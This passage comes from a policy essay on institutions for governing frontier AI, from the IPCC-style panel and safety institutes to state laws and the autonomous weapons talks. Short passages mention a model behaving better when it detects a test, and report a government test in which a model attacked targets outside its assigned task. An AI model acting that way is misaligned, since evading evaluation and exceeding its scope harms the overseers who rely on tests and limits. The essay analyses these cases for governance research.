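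- a commission of experts to establish what is known about the risks and benefits, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC);
- an organisation to set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance, similar to the UN's civil aviation agency;
- a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, similar to the vaccine alliance Gavi;
- a joint safety project with its own researchers and computers, similar to the physics laboratory CERN.

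None of these institutions would be easy to run. The latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, but advanced AI had no comparable body of research, so governments would find it easier to influence an AI commission to serve their interests. A standards body might work too slowly. A partnership that distributes powerful models could spread the dangers along with the benefits, and a safety project might draw researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

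Checking compliance would also become harder with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. A model that costs $50 million to train would then cost $50,000 six years later. Inspectors could perhaps find the large data centre needed to train it at first, but not everyone who could afford to train it by then. A body that monitors large training runs can therefore control the newest abilities for a few years, but then has to rely on other methods.

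They took no position on whether these bodies should be new or grow out of existing ones, and they saw a problem with starting small. A few like-minded governments can agree on rules faster than a hundred can, but the others may be harder to enlist later if they had no part in writing them. An early choice about membership could therefore have lasting effects.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept much of the evidence about misuse but reject the conclusion others draw from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agree that a model can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud. So they argue that developers are badly placed to prevent fraud, and that the main defences should be email filters, safer browsers and staff training. By the same reasoning,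 the best place to stop someone from making a biological weapon is where they buy the materials.

They call their general approach resilience, which means preparing a society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on publishing weights. They think nonproliferation is impractical because the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, and harmful because it leaves everyone dependent on a few companies. Computer worms spread around the world in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it.

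Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, ideally competing with each other, instead of one in charge of everything. They also want regulators to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

They acknowledge that this position depends on how dangerous AI itself might become. Making models widely available helps defenders if the main danger comes from people, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Catastrophic misalignment means an AI system doing enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions. They call this risk speculative because further research could show that it is zero. Their main reason for doubting it is that organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them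 quickly would soon be switched off.

This is reasonable for a robot in a shop. It is less reassuring for a system that can attack computer networks, because it could do damage during testing, or for one that behaves better when it detects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI tools can help detect it. Whether detection will keep pace is an empirical question, and an organisation that cannot answer it should be slow to rely on tests alone.

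In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their account of its dangers. Thompson thought that dangers unknown even to developers made AI abnormal and justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

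They argue that such interventions tend to grow. Control over nuclear weapons has taken an inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equally good bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then perhaps decide what researchers may publish. In the 1990s, American officials took some steps like these against encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. They tried to limit encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

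The encryption case shows that a government can misjudge a technology, but the same paper also notes that Americans have accepted wider government powers at other times, as when dynamite terrorism spurred the growth of FBI surveillance. Even a delay of a few months can be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders time to repair weaknesses, if officials do it well. That extra time alone could justify a frontier body.

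The drawback of resilience is that it needs far more people to act. Someone has to find money to protect schools, hospitals and small power companies, and persuade many agencies to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is bad at this, and that the difficulty makes a single order to a few companies look attractive. If governments can't achieve resilience, a dedicated institution, though second best, may still be better than nothing.

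### The objection about attention

AlgorithmWatch, a European campaigning organisation that investigates the use of automated systems, has a different complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the "outsized attention" that artificial general intelligence receives while existing models already need governing. They do not deny that AI carries long-term risks.

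Loi and colleagues argue that if people assume superintelligence is coming, they ask only how to make it safe, and citizens lose the chance to ask whether anyone should build it and under what limits. They also object to how some advocates of safety work multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives. The result exceeds any benefit to people alive now, so no violation of present rights can ever count for much against it. Loi and colleagues say the probabilities are personal judgements that look like measurements. They see a commercial interest in focusing on hypothetical disasters too, since a company can fund research on them without changing any product it sells.

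They think work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other, but that this fails in practice when one side's method always ranks its own subject first. This directly challenges Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had expected the two groups to cooperate. The objection is fair against anyone who reasons from unlimited future lives. It is much weaker against Anderljung and colleagues, who argue from threats to the safety of people alive today, and also weaker against the simplest form of Karnofsky's argument, which needs only a one-in-ten chance of something very bad.

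A separate frontier body would make the imbalance they describe more permanent by giving frontier risks their own staff and budget. But it might also protect the rest of AI policy. An agency with a single general budget can move staff from discrimination to superintelligence when ministers become frightened, whereas a separate body leaves the older team in place. The effect depends on whether the new body's funding adds to the existing AI policy budget or is taken from it.

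Loi and colleagues hope that today's decisions will leave behind institutions able to face "whatever future arrives". They also suggest that rights violations could erode democracy and make countries less able to cooperate, leaving them helpless against an existential threat. This is close to Dafoe's argument about social media. Critics of the long-term camp can therefore accept a version of the bridging claim in which the early institutions that matter are strong courts and accountable governments.

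### Founding a body or changing an old one

In 2021, as the EU was starting to debate the AI Act, Stix argued that institutions are difficult to change once established, and that they then help or constrain whatever governments try later. She also argued that building a suitable body from scratch can be quicker, cheaper and more effective than using up time and goodwill to reform an unsuitable one.

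Both claims can be true. If old bodies resist change, governments have a reason to found a new one for each new problem, but each new body will resist change too. Founding one saves a government effort now and makes it harder to adapt later. This problem is worse when nobody can predict what the body will have to do, and Stix thought it difficult or impossible to forecast what AI governance would need even in the near future.

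She did not think adding to existing structures was a safe alternative. Several governments had tried adding a commissioner for future generations to their existing institutions, and most of those attempts soon failed. She also thought an institution needs its own technical staff and equipment, because officials who can't check claims about AI have to rely on what companies tell them.

As a concrete example, she imagined a European AI Agency. The European Parliament had called for one in 2017 and 2019, but the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include one. She thought it not unlikely that the EU would have one within ten years. It might coordinate national authorities, analyse the state of AI, develop policy proposals or investigate compliance with the rules. She expected a real agency to mix these roles, and thought it should have some independence from the Commission so that it could propose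 needed policies as well as those officials wanted.

The Commission set up the AI Office less than three years later, by its own decision in January 2024. It built the office largely from a directorate that already worked on AI policy, and the directorate's director stayed in charge. The office does some of each of the four jobs: it coordinates with national authorities, monitors models, can investigate companies, and organised the drafting of the Code of Practice. But it is part of the Commission and answers to it. All her examples of what an agency would supervise also concerned high-risk applications, while the office's most distinctive powers are over general-purpose models.

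So the EU was fastest when it converted something it already had, contrary to Stix's suggestion that starting afresh may be quicker. An independent agency would have needed its own founding law, and legislators would have argued about its seat, budget and board. The drawback of the faster route is that the same institution both promotes European AI and polices it. The IAEA has had a similar dual role in nuclear energy since 1957.

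### When a central body is worse than none

At the international level, Cihon and colleagues compared having one AI organisation with having many. A central body is cheaper to take part in, especially for small countries and campaign groups that can't send people to every meeting, and it has more influence over governments. But they also identified circumstances in which the world would be better off without one.

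Creating a central body can take so long that the problem changes in the meantime. Governments needed three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and eight more to bring it into force. Negotiations take even longer when more countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 countries 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI develops quickly, and a few states and companies know far more about it than the rest, an imbalance that also tends to prolong negotiations.

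A dedicated institution may also be designed badly and then resist repair. A company that wants weaker rules needs to lobby only that one body. If the body fails publicly, governments may lose faith in the idea and reject a better proposal later. The most harmful case may be a body that is ineffective but survives, since its members can point to it whenever somebody suggests an alternative.

Broad treaties are also seldom demanding. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still withdrew. For AI, governments might do better to settle a few narrow questions, each among the countries that matter most to it.

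The alternative also has faults, because states and companies can take a dispute to whichever forum suits them. The leading AI companies, for example, sent people to the OECD's expert group in 2018–2019 but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. Competition among regulators, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would let companies do the same unless every regulator enforced a common minimum standard.

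Cihon and colleagues proposed remedies that limit lock-in. Governments can renegotiate at fixed intervals, add parts to a treaty one at a time, write principles instead of detailed rules, or include a clause that ends the arrangement unless members renew it. These provisions make a body easier to repair but also easier to abolish.

Cihon and colleagues gave an example of a method spreading from one institution to another. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone took the method of setting numerical targets with dates from an earlier treaty on air pollution. The Kyoto negotiators copied it in turn, and most countries still frame their climate pledges this way. Citing Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Cihon and colleagues concluded that choices about present AI would probably shape later ones. If influence spreads through copying, earlier AI governance could still shape a separate frontier body,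 because the people who write its rules could borrow from existing ones.

### What governments built

Since 2018, governments have tried most of these arrangements.

| Body or rule | Began | New, layered or converted | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | new, inside a ministry | renamed in 2024 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | new, with staff hosted by the OECD | merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 |
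| UK AI Safety Institute | 2023 | new, inside a ministry | renamed in 2025, still testing models |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | layered on NIST | renamed in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | converted, with added powers | enforcing the rules for general-purpose models |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | new, under the General Assembly | members appointed in 2026 |
| California's frontier law | 2025 | layered on existing state offices | in force since January 2026 |
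| New York's frontier law | 2025 | new office inside a financial regulator | takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | 2026 | new, without legal force | signed in September 2026 |

Britain offers the cleanest comparison because it founded a separate body for each set of concerns. The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise on data and AI. Stix illustrated what an analysing institution does with the centre's AI Barometer, a survey of the opportunities and risks of AI in particular sectors. Ministers promised the centre a legal basis but never provided one.

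In April 2023 UK ministers announced a taskforce on the models behind systems like ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million, and in November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was as well placed as any early AI institution to grow into a frontier body, but the government built a new one in the same ministry. The taskforce hired machine-learning researchers from universities and companies and tested models itself, while the centre had mainly produced reports and guidance. The government let the terms of the centre's advisory board expire in September 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

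That choice supports Stix on speed, since the new institute was running about seven months after the first announcement. What has happened since fits less well with her view that new bodies are difficult to change. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its attention from bias and free speech towards crime and national security, which was easy because no statute defined its purpose. Without a statute, it also has no power to demand a model from a company and depends on agreements. In September 2026 the government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no frontier AI bill, while Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

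The institute still gets to test important models before release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, an article in The Next Web, describes the institute's September 2026 report on a version of OpenAI's flagship model with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. This gives some support to the premise about unexpected abilities, and it came from the sort of technical staff that Stix thought governments would need. A sector regulator would have had little reason to run the test.

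The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as Britain, but placed it inside NIST, the standards agency founded in 1901. NIST gave it laboratories, contacts with industry and a reputation for neutrality. Being part of NIST also gave it some protection, since the institute survived when President Trump revoked the Biden order. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title as Britain had. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and presented it as industry's main contact in government for testing.

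Adding a frontier body to an existing agency that has other work may therefore help the body outlast a change of government, though the evidence is one case. The older agency did not preserve the body's original purpose. Both institutes only partly pass the first check for persistence, because they still test advanced models but for a narrower set of dangers.

The international bodies go back furthest in the early debate. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled loosely on the IPCC. The United States opposed it in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD. Those talks led to the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 members launched in June 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD and working groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. In July 2024 its members and the OECD combined their AI work under the partnership's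 name, bringing together 44 countries.

By that measure the partnership lasted four years as a separate body. Its name and some of its projects survive inside an organisation that had adopted AI principles a year before the partnership began. This looks like the self-organising that Cihon and colleagues hoped for, since two overlapping groups merged and reduced the burden of taking part. It also fits their warning about moving to a more comfortable forum, because what was proposed as a worldwide scientific panel became a group of mostly richer countries.

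The original idea returned at the United Nations in August 2025, when the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's first report was due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its reports are to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, an approach that Ho and colleagues had recommended borrowing from the IPCC. The panel covers non-military AI in general, so its remit is broader than that of the frontier commission they described.

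Meanwhile, the British government had started a less formal effort. After a summit in November 2023, it asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, to lead an international report on the safety of advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the UN panel existed. Ho and colleagues had suspected that fast progress might call for smaller panels with less political authority, and they were right about the timing. It is unclear whether governments outside the group that began the report will trust it as much as one from the UN.

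### State laws

American states have enforced frontier rules mostly through offices that already existed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2025 essay that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp during the fight over this bill.

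A year later Newsom signed a lighter law with no such board. Companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish information about its risks, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Using an existing office saved the state the cost of founding a regulator, but the office had no particular knowledge of AI, so its staff might not understand the reports.

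New York went slightly further. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets up an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose information, which is probably more useful here than experience with computers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Illinois has since adopted its own frontier AI law.

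These laws require less than either side's arguments might suggest. They cover publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and protecting employees who speak up, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor say would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. None of the laws requires a licence. The two sides have disagreed most sharply over separate institutions when discussing powers that no American state has so far created, while legislators have passed measures that many people on both sides could accept. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues had likewise put visibility for regulators before licensing.

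How long the state laws last will depend partly on the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress can override a state law, or a court can strike it down, even after the state has enforced it for years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

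AI companies had made a voluntary agreement at the White House before. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised President Biden that they would have their models tested before release. But the accord's arrangements resemble those of company law more than anything in AI policy. In 2002, after an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress strengthened the rules on public companies' internal controls, outside auditors and audit committees, which are made up of board members. If the drafters had that in mind, the accord converts company law to a new use, but without a regulator like the one that can punish a public company for false accounts.

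Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, the accord is an extraordinary intervention in two respects, because it addresses harms that are mostly still to come and the president arranged it without Congress. Yet it is a mild measure, since it restricts only its signatories, and they can apparently leave without penalty. A later president could discard it as easily as Trump discarded Biden's order.

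Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. From 2017 to 2020 Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the auditing rules for public companies. If the force gets staff and duties, the United States will have a frontier body separate from the centre at NIST, and the two will have to settle which one the companies answer to.

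## Did talks on autonomous weapons set a precedent for advanced AI?

Governments that write rules for AI usually leave out its military uses. The EU's AI Act exempts them, and the UN's scientific panel covers only non-military AI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he argued that people worried about advanced AI should address military uses, because an agreement on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would be practice for governing far more powerful systems. Of the versions of the bridging claim, this one most openly supports a present policy for the precedent it would set.

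### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre began with parallels between autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence. Rivals have reason to race for both, governments and armies are likely to get involved and keep secrets, and people may lose control of systems they cannot predict. In both cases, the danger comes at first from systems that work badly and later from systems that work well.

He expected the methods and institutions for governing advanced AI to develop slowly from earlier ones. They might grow out of bodies such as the OECD, but he noted that such bodies deliberately avoid military questions to make agreement easier, and those questions would dominate the worst kind of race. Negotiating over weapons would give rival powers practice in cooperating on military questions, and success would show each country that it could gain from shared restraint.

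Aguirre also thought weapons offered the easiest win. When AI researchers voted on a list of principles drawn up at an FLI conference, the one against an arms race in autonomous weapons ranked first. In a European poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 73% of people supported a treaty. Few companies were yet making money from such weapons. He wanted to ban only some of them, starting with small, cheap drones that hunt people, which he thought gave major powers little real advantage. He would have left missile defences alone.

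A few months earlier, *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) had called for "policy precedents that create a dependent path" towards a good long-term outcome. Jones also argued on moral grounds that if the world accepts that a machine may decide to kill someone, it becomes hard to insist on human responsibility for lesser decisions, such as those in courts and hospitals.

An agreement on autonomous weapons would also help show whether the early commitments Dafoe wanted could survive military competition. A rule that armies had already kept under pressure would be better evidence of what might hold later than an untested one.

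One of Aguirre's two other reasons, neither of which depends on precedent, was that cheap armed drones could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon. He estimated that enough of them to kill 100,000 people would cost about $40 million. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* found drone swarms unlikely to become an existential risk by themselves. It listed conditions for a global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than a dollar and defences that lag behind.

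The other reason was the risk of a larger war. Suppose *N* soldiers would die in a war between human armies, and the war has a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. Expected deaths are *N* + *pM*. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability to *q*, expected deaths are *qM*. The machines therefore cost lives on balance whenever

(*q* − *p*) × *M* > *N*.

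If autonomous weapons would save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising the chance of nuclear war by one in 20,000 would cancel out the lives saved. An increase that small is plausible, but so is a small decrease. One reader of the essay replied that a clash is less likely to escalate if nobody dies in it, and neither side had data to settle the question.

### Objections from people who shared the worry

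Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka replied to Aguirre on LessWrong, the online forum they help run. Pace thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first very powerful AI would come from attempts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and he doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that case. Aguirre agreed that work at places like the OECD would then matter more, but he wanted to prepare for several futures. Companies selling services have built the leading models so far, which supports Pace's view, though armies have become customers too.

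Pace also feared that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill needed for later AI rules. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was fixed, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. He said that if he had to choose, he would prefer a treaty on powerful AI. On Page's account of lock-in, whether one treaty would hinder the other depends on what they would compete for. Foreign ministries have limited time, but diplomats who have negotiated one AI agreement should be better at negotiating the next.

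Habryka's version of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns trust in particular people. He argued that if FLI campaigned for a bad or unnecessary rule on weapons, officials and companies would be less likely to listen when the same people asked for rules on advanced AI. He and Pace wanted to see a specific, workable proposal before a campaign began. Aguirre had listed possible provisions, but FLI was already campaigning.

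A weak treaty might do more harm than none. Pace doubted that requiring a "human in the loop" would change much if it meant someone in an office pressing "confirm" every time without understanding what the system was doing. If governments accepted that as control over weapons, they could accept the same for more powerful systems. Jones was less worried about weak treaties and considered the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 good for the world on balance, even though it has no enforcement mechanism. Most countries have stayed away from biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. A government negotiating over advanced AI could use this record to argue for or against a treaty without enforcement.

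Another reader thought a ban would set the wrong precedent, since the aim with advanced AI is to develop it responsibly and armies could practise doing that with weapons. Aguirre replied that nobody serious wanted to ban every kind, so armies could still practise on the many that remained. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, had gone further and told effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, not to work for a ban at all.

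Christian Ruhl (2022) accepted that autonomous weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war and of a dangerous race in AI. But he judged that a treaty ban was not the most tractable solution in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors. He recommended confidence-building measures, modest steps that make rivals more predictable to each other, such as advance notice of exercises. He would begin with the few states most likely to use the weapons, perhaps two at a time. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* suggests that policymakers may be more willing to listen to concerns about military AI than about AI safety in general, because military AI matters to American national security. This supports Aguirre's focus on autonomous weapons, though not his choice of a treaty.

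### Geneva, 2017 to 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In December 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute, 26 countries, including China, supported some kind of ban by April 2018.

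In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held to account. The principles have no legal force of their own and ban nothing.

Members decide by consensus, so one government can stop a new rule. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits at the December 2021 review conference, which reaffirmed the principles and sent the subject back to the experts. The Swiss delegation complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule. Campaigners called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing states make their own treaty, as some had done for anti-personnel mines in 1997.

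Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later another by 166 to 3. The Assembly requested reports and consultations but could not oblige governments to negotiate. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

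Four military powers, China, Israel, Russia and the United States, refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In October, however, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

The next review conference met in Geneva the following month and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord over two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks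 on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

The new mandate goes beyond discussion. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group must develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In 2020, Jones predicted that the forum would produce "incremental progress at best", largely because its decisions require unanimity, and that still describes its progress well six years later.

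The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Major powers had little need for such lasers, but armed drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. A critic of Aguirre's essay had predicted that autonomous weapons would be a relatively easy subject only until they became useful in battle. The landmine treaty was made without the major powers, yet five European countries that border Russia left it in the winter of 2025–26, which suggests that even such a rule can weaken when war comes closer.

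The forum's survival may be a problem. In 2021 its members failed to agree on limits but declared that the convention remained the right place to discuss them. Cihon and colleagues had warned about ineffective bodies that survive in this way.

Jones argued that if governments could not stop an arms race in autonomous weapons, it was "nearly impossible to see" how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence. The closer Aguirre's parallels are, the more the deadlock in Geneva suggests that an agreement on advanced AI will be hard to reach. If the parallels are poor, the deadlock means little, but success would not have set much of a precedent either. The parallels may also hold only in part, because governments might fear losing control of an advanced system themselves, which would give them a reason for restraint that drones do not.

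### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" has had more success than the treaty. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013, and Jones defined autonomous weapons as those that lack it. Its vagueness helped it spread, because governments could endorse it without settling how much control was enough. American policy instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the 2019 principles also avoid Article 36's phrase.

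Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. With a frontier model, control usually means that its developer can direct, correct and shut down the model. A commander could approve every strike proposed by a system that nobody could correct, or have no say over the individual strikes of a system that is easy to switch off. So the phrase would need a new meaning before it could be much use in rules for advanced AI.

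The main laws on frontier models mostly use different wording from the weapons debate. The AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, and the EU's Code of Practice deals with loss of control. California's law comes closest, because the catastrophic risks it covers include a model committing a cyber-attack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". But European data-protection regulators had been asking for meaningful rather than token oversight of automated decisions since 2017, so the wording need not have come from the weapons debate. The California law also uses it to describe a danger, while the campaigners use it to state a requirement.

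The norm of human control appears more clearly where frontier AI is applied to weapons. Founders Pledge says that Anthropic's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop was central to the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. It also notes that Presidents Biden and Xi publicly agreed to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and that the United States wrote this into law soon afterwards. Founders Pledge has an interest in this account because it had funded earlier talks between American and Chinese experts, but the episode fits Ruhl's advice to start with two powerful states. Neither case extends the norm beyond the use of force. The American government had also committed to human control of nuclear launches in 2022, so its position can be explained without the Geneva talks.

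The people who designed rules for frontier AI had other models available. Ho and colleagues did not base any of the international bodies they described in 2023 on the weapons talks. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines discussed autonomous weapons next to a passage on longer-term concerns, but the Commission's proposal for the AI Act addressed neither. Once lawmakers had excluded military uses from the Act, they had little reason to consult the diplomatic talks on weapons.

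Aguirre predicted what a successful agreement on autonomous weapons would do, and governments have not made one, so a failure to find any citation of the talks or clause copied from them would not refute him. It would count against the weaker idea that talks are useful practice even when they fail, but not decisively, because these talks have produced little to copy. The ozone negotiators could borrow numerical targets from an earlier treaty, whereas the Geneva talks have yet to produce an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, let alone a way to check whether a country has built one.

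Documents also wouldn't show what people learned from the talks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, became the UN's technology envoy in 2022. His office supported the advisory body that proposed the scientific panel on AI. This is the kind of influence Dafoe expected from early work. Gill might have been appointed without the weapons talks, but they gave him two years of experience leading governments through arguments about AI.

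## Is it better to decide early or to wait?

Aguirre campaigned for an early weapons treaty because he thought he already knew what a good precedent would be. Anyone who hopes to shape advanced AI through present choices needs similar confidence, and the steering premise assumes people have good grounds for it. If early choices last, mistakes will last too, so someone who chooses badly more often than well would do less harm if none of her choices survived.

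### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology while it is young but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", partly because many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with Collingridge's advice for dealing with it. He favoured decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. If nobody knows what fixing a mistake would cost, he recommended the option with the lowest fixed costs. He also advised keeping several options open and avoiding decisions that people cannot take in small steps.

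Collingridge drew on cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, but his advice also applies to rules. A legislature can fairly easily amend a requirement to report incidents, while a treaty that gives some members a veto may be almost impossible to change. Publishing a model's weights fails his test completely because nobody can recall them.

The dilemma has also proved less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well over the past forty years. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. Yet the article attributes about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident, and 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone to American coal power stations. Nuclear plants were few, competent organisations ran most of them, and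 engineers could build in several layers of protection.

Governments have had more trouble with risks whose causes are newly discovered, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies that are diffuse and hard to define. AI in everyday use fits all three descriptions. Training a frontier model is closer to the nuclear case, because only a few technically capable companies can do it. So in 2019 people probably had a better chance of writing a good early rule for laboratories than for AI's effects on society. That advantage shrinks every year as training costs fall.

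*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* proposes looking for a "sweet spot" in Collingridge's dilemma, 5 to 15 years ahead. Work on present harms tends to react to scandals, such as the sharing of patient data between DeepMind and a London hospital group. Work on human-level AI rests on such broad assumptions that it gives little guidance on what to do now. In the 5-to-15-year range, people can reason from current research before vested interests form around the results. The Cambridge researchers wanted AI scientists to help, because non-specialists' intuitions about future systems are often poor. They also wanted to find actions that would do well in many futures.

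Such an exercise could have helped the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act without a chapter on general-purpose models. But the same case raises a doubt about the range of years. ChatGPT came out about two and a half years after GPT-3. If a research result can become a mass product that quickly, many of the important interests will be entrenched before the five-year mark.

### Flynn and Levanoff

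The people who made the bridging claim used path dependence to argue for acting early, but a year before Baum's paper, Carrick Flynn had used it to argue for waiting. Flynn worked on AI strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), he reported that people who shared his concerns widely agreed that they should not yet propose concrete policies. They did not know whether to support a national AI laboratory, looser intellectual-property law for machine learning, or strict liability for accidents, which would make developers pay even if they had not been careless. He pointed out that once people have successfully lobbied for a law, it is hard to get the opposite law passed.

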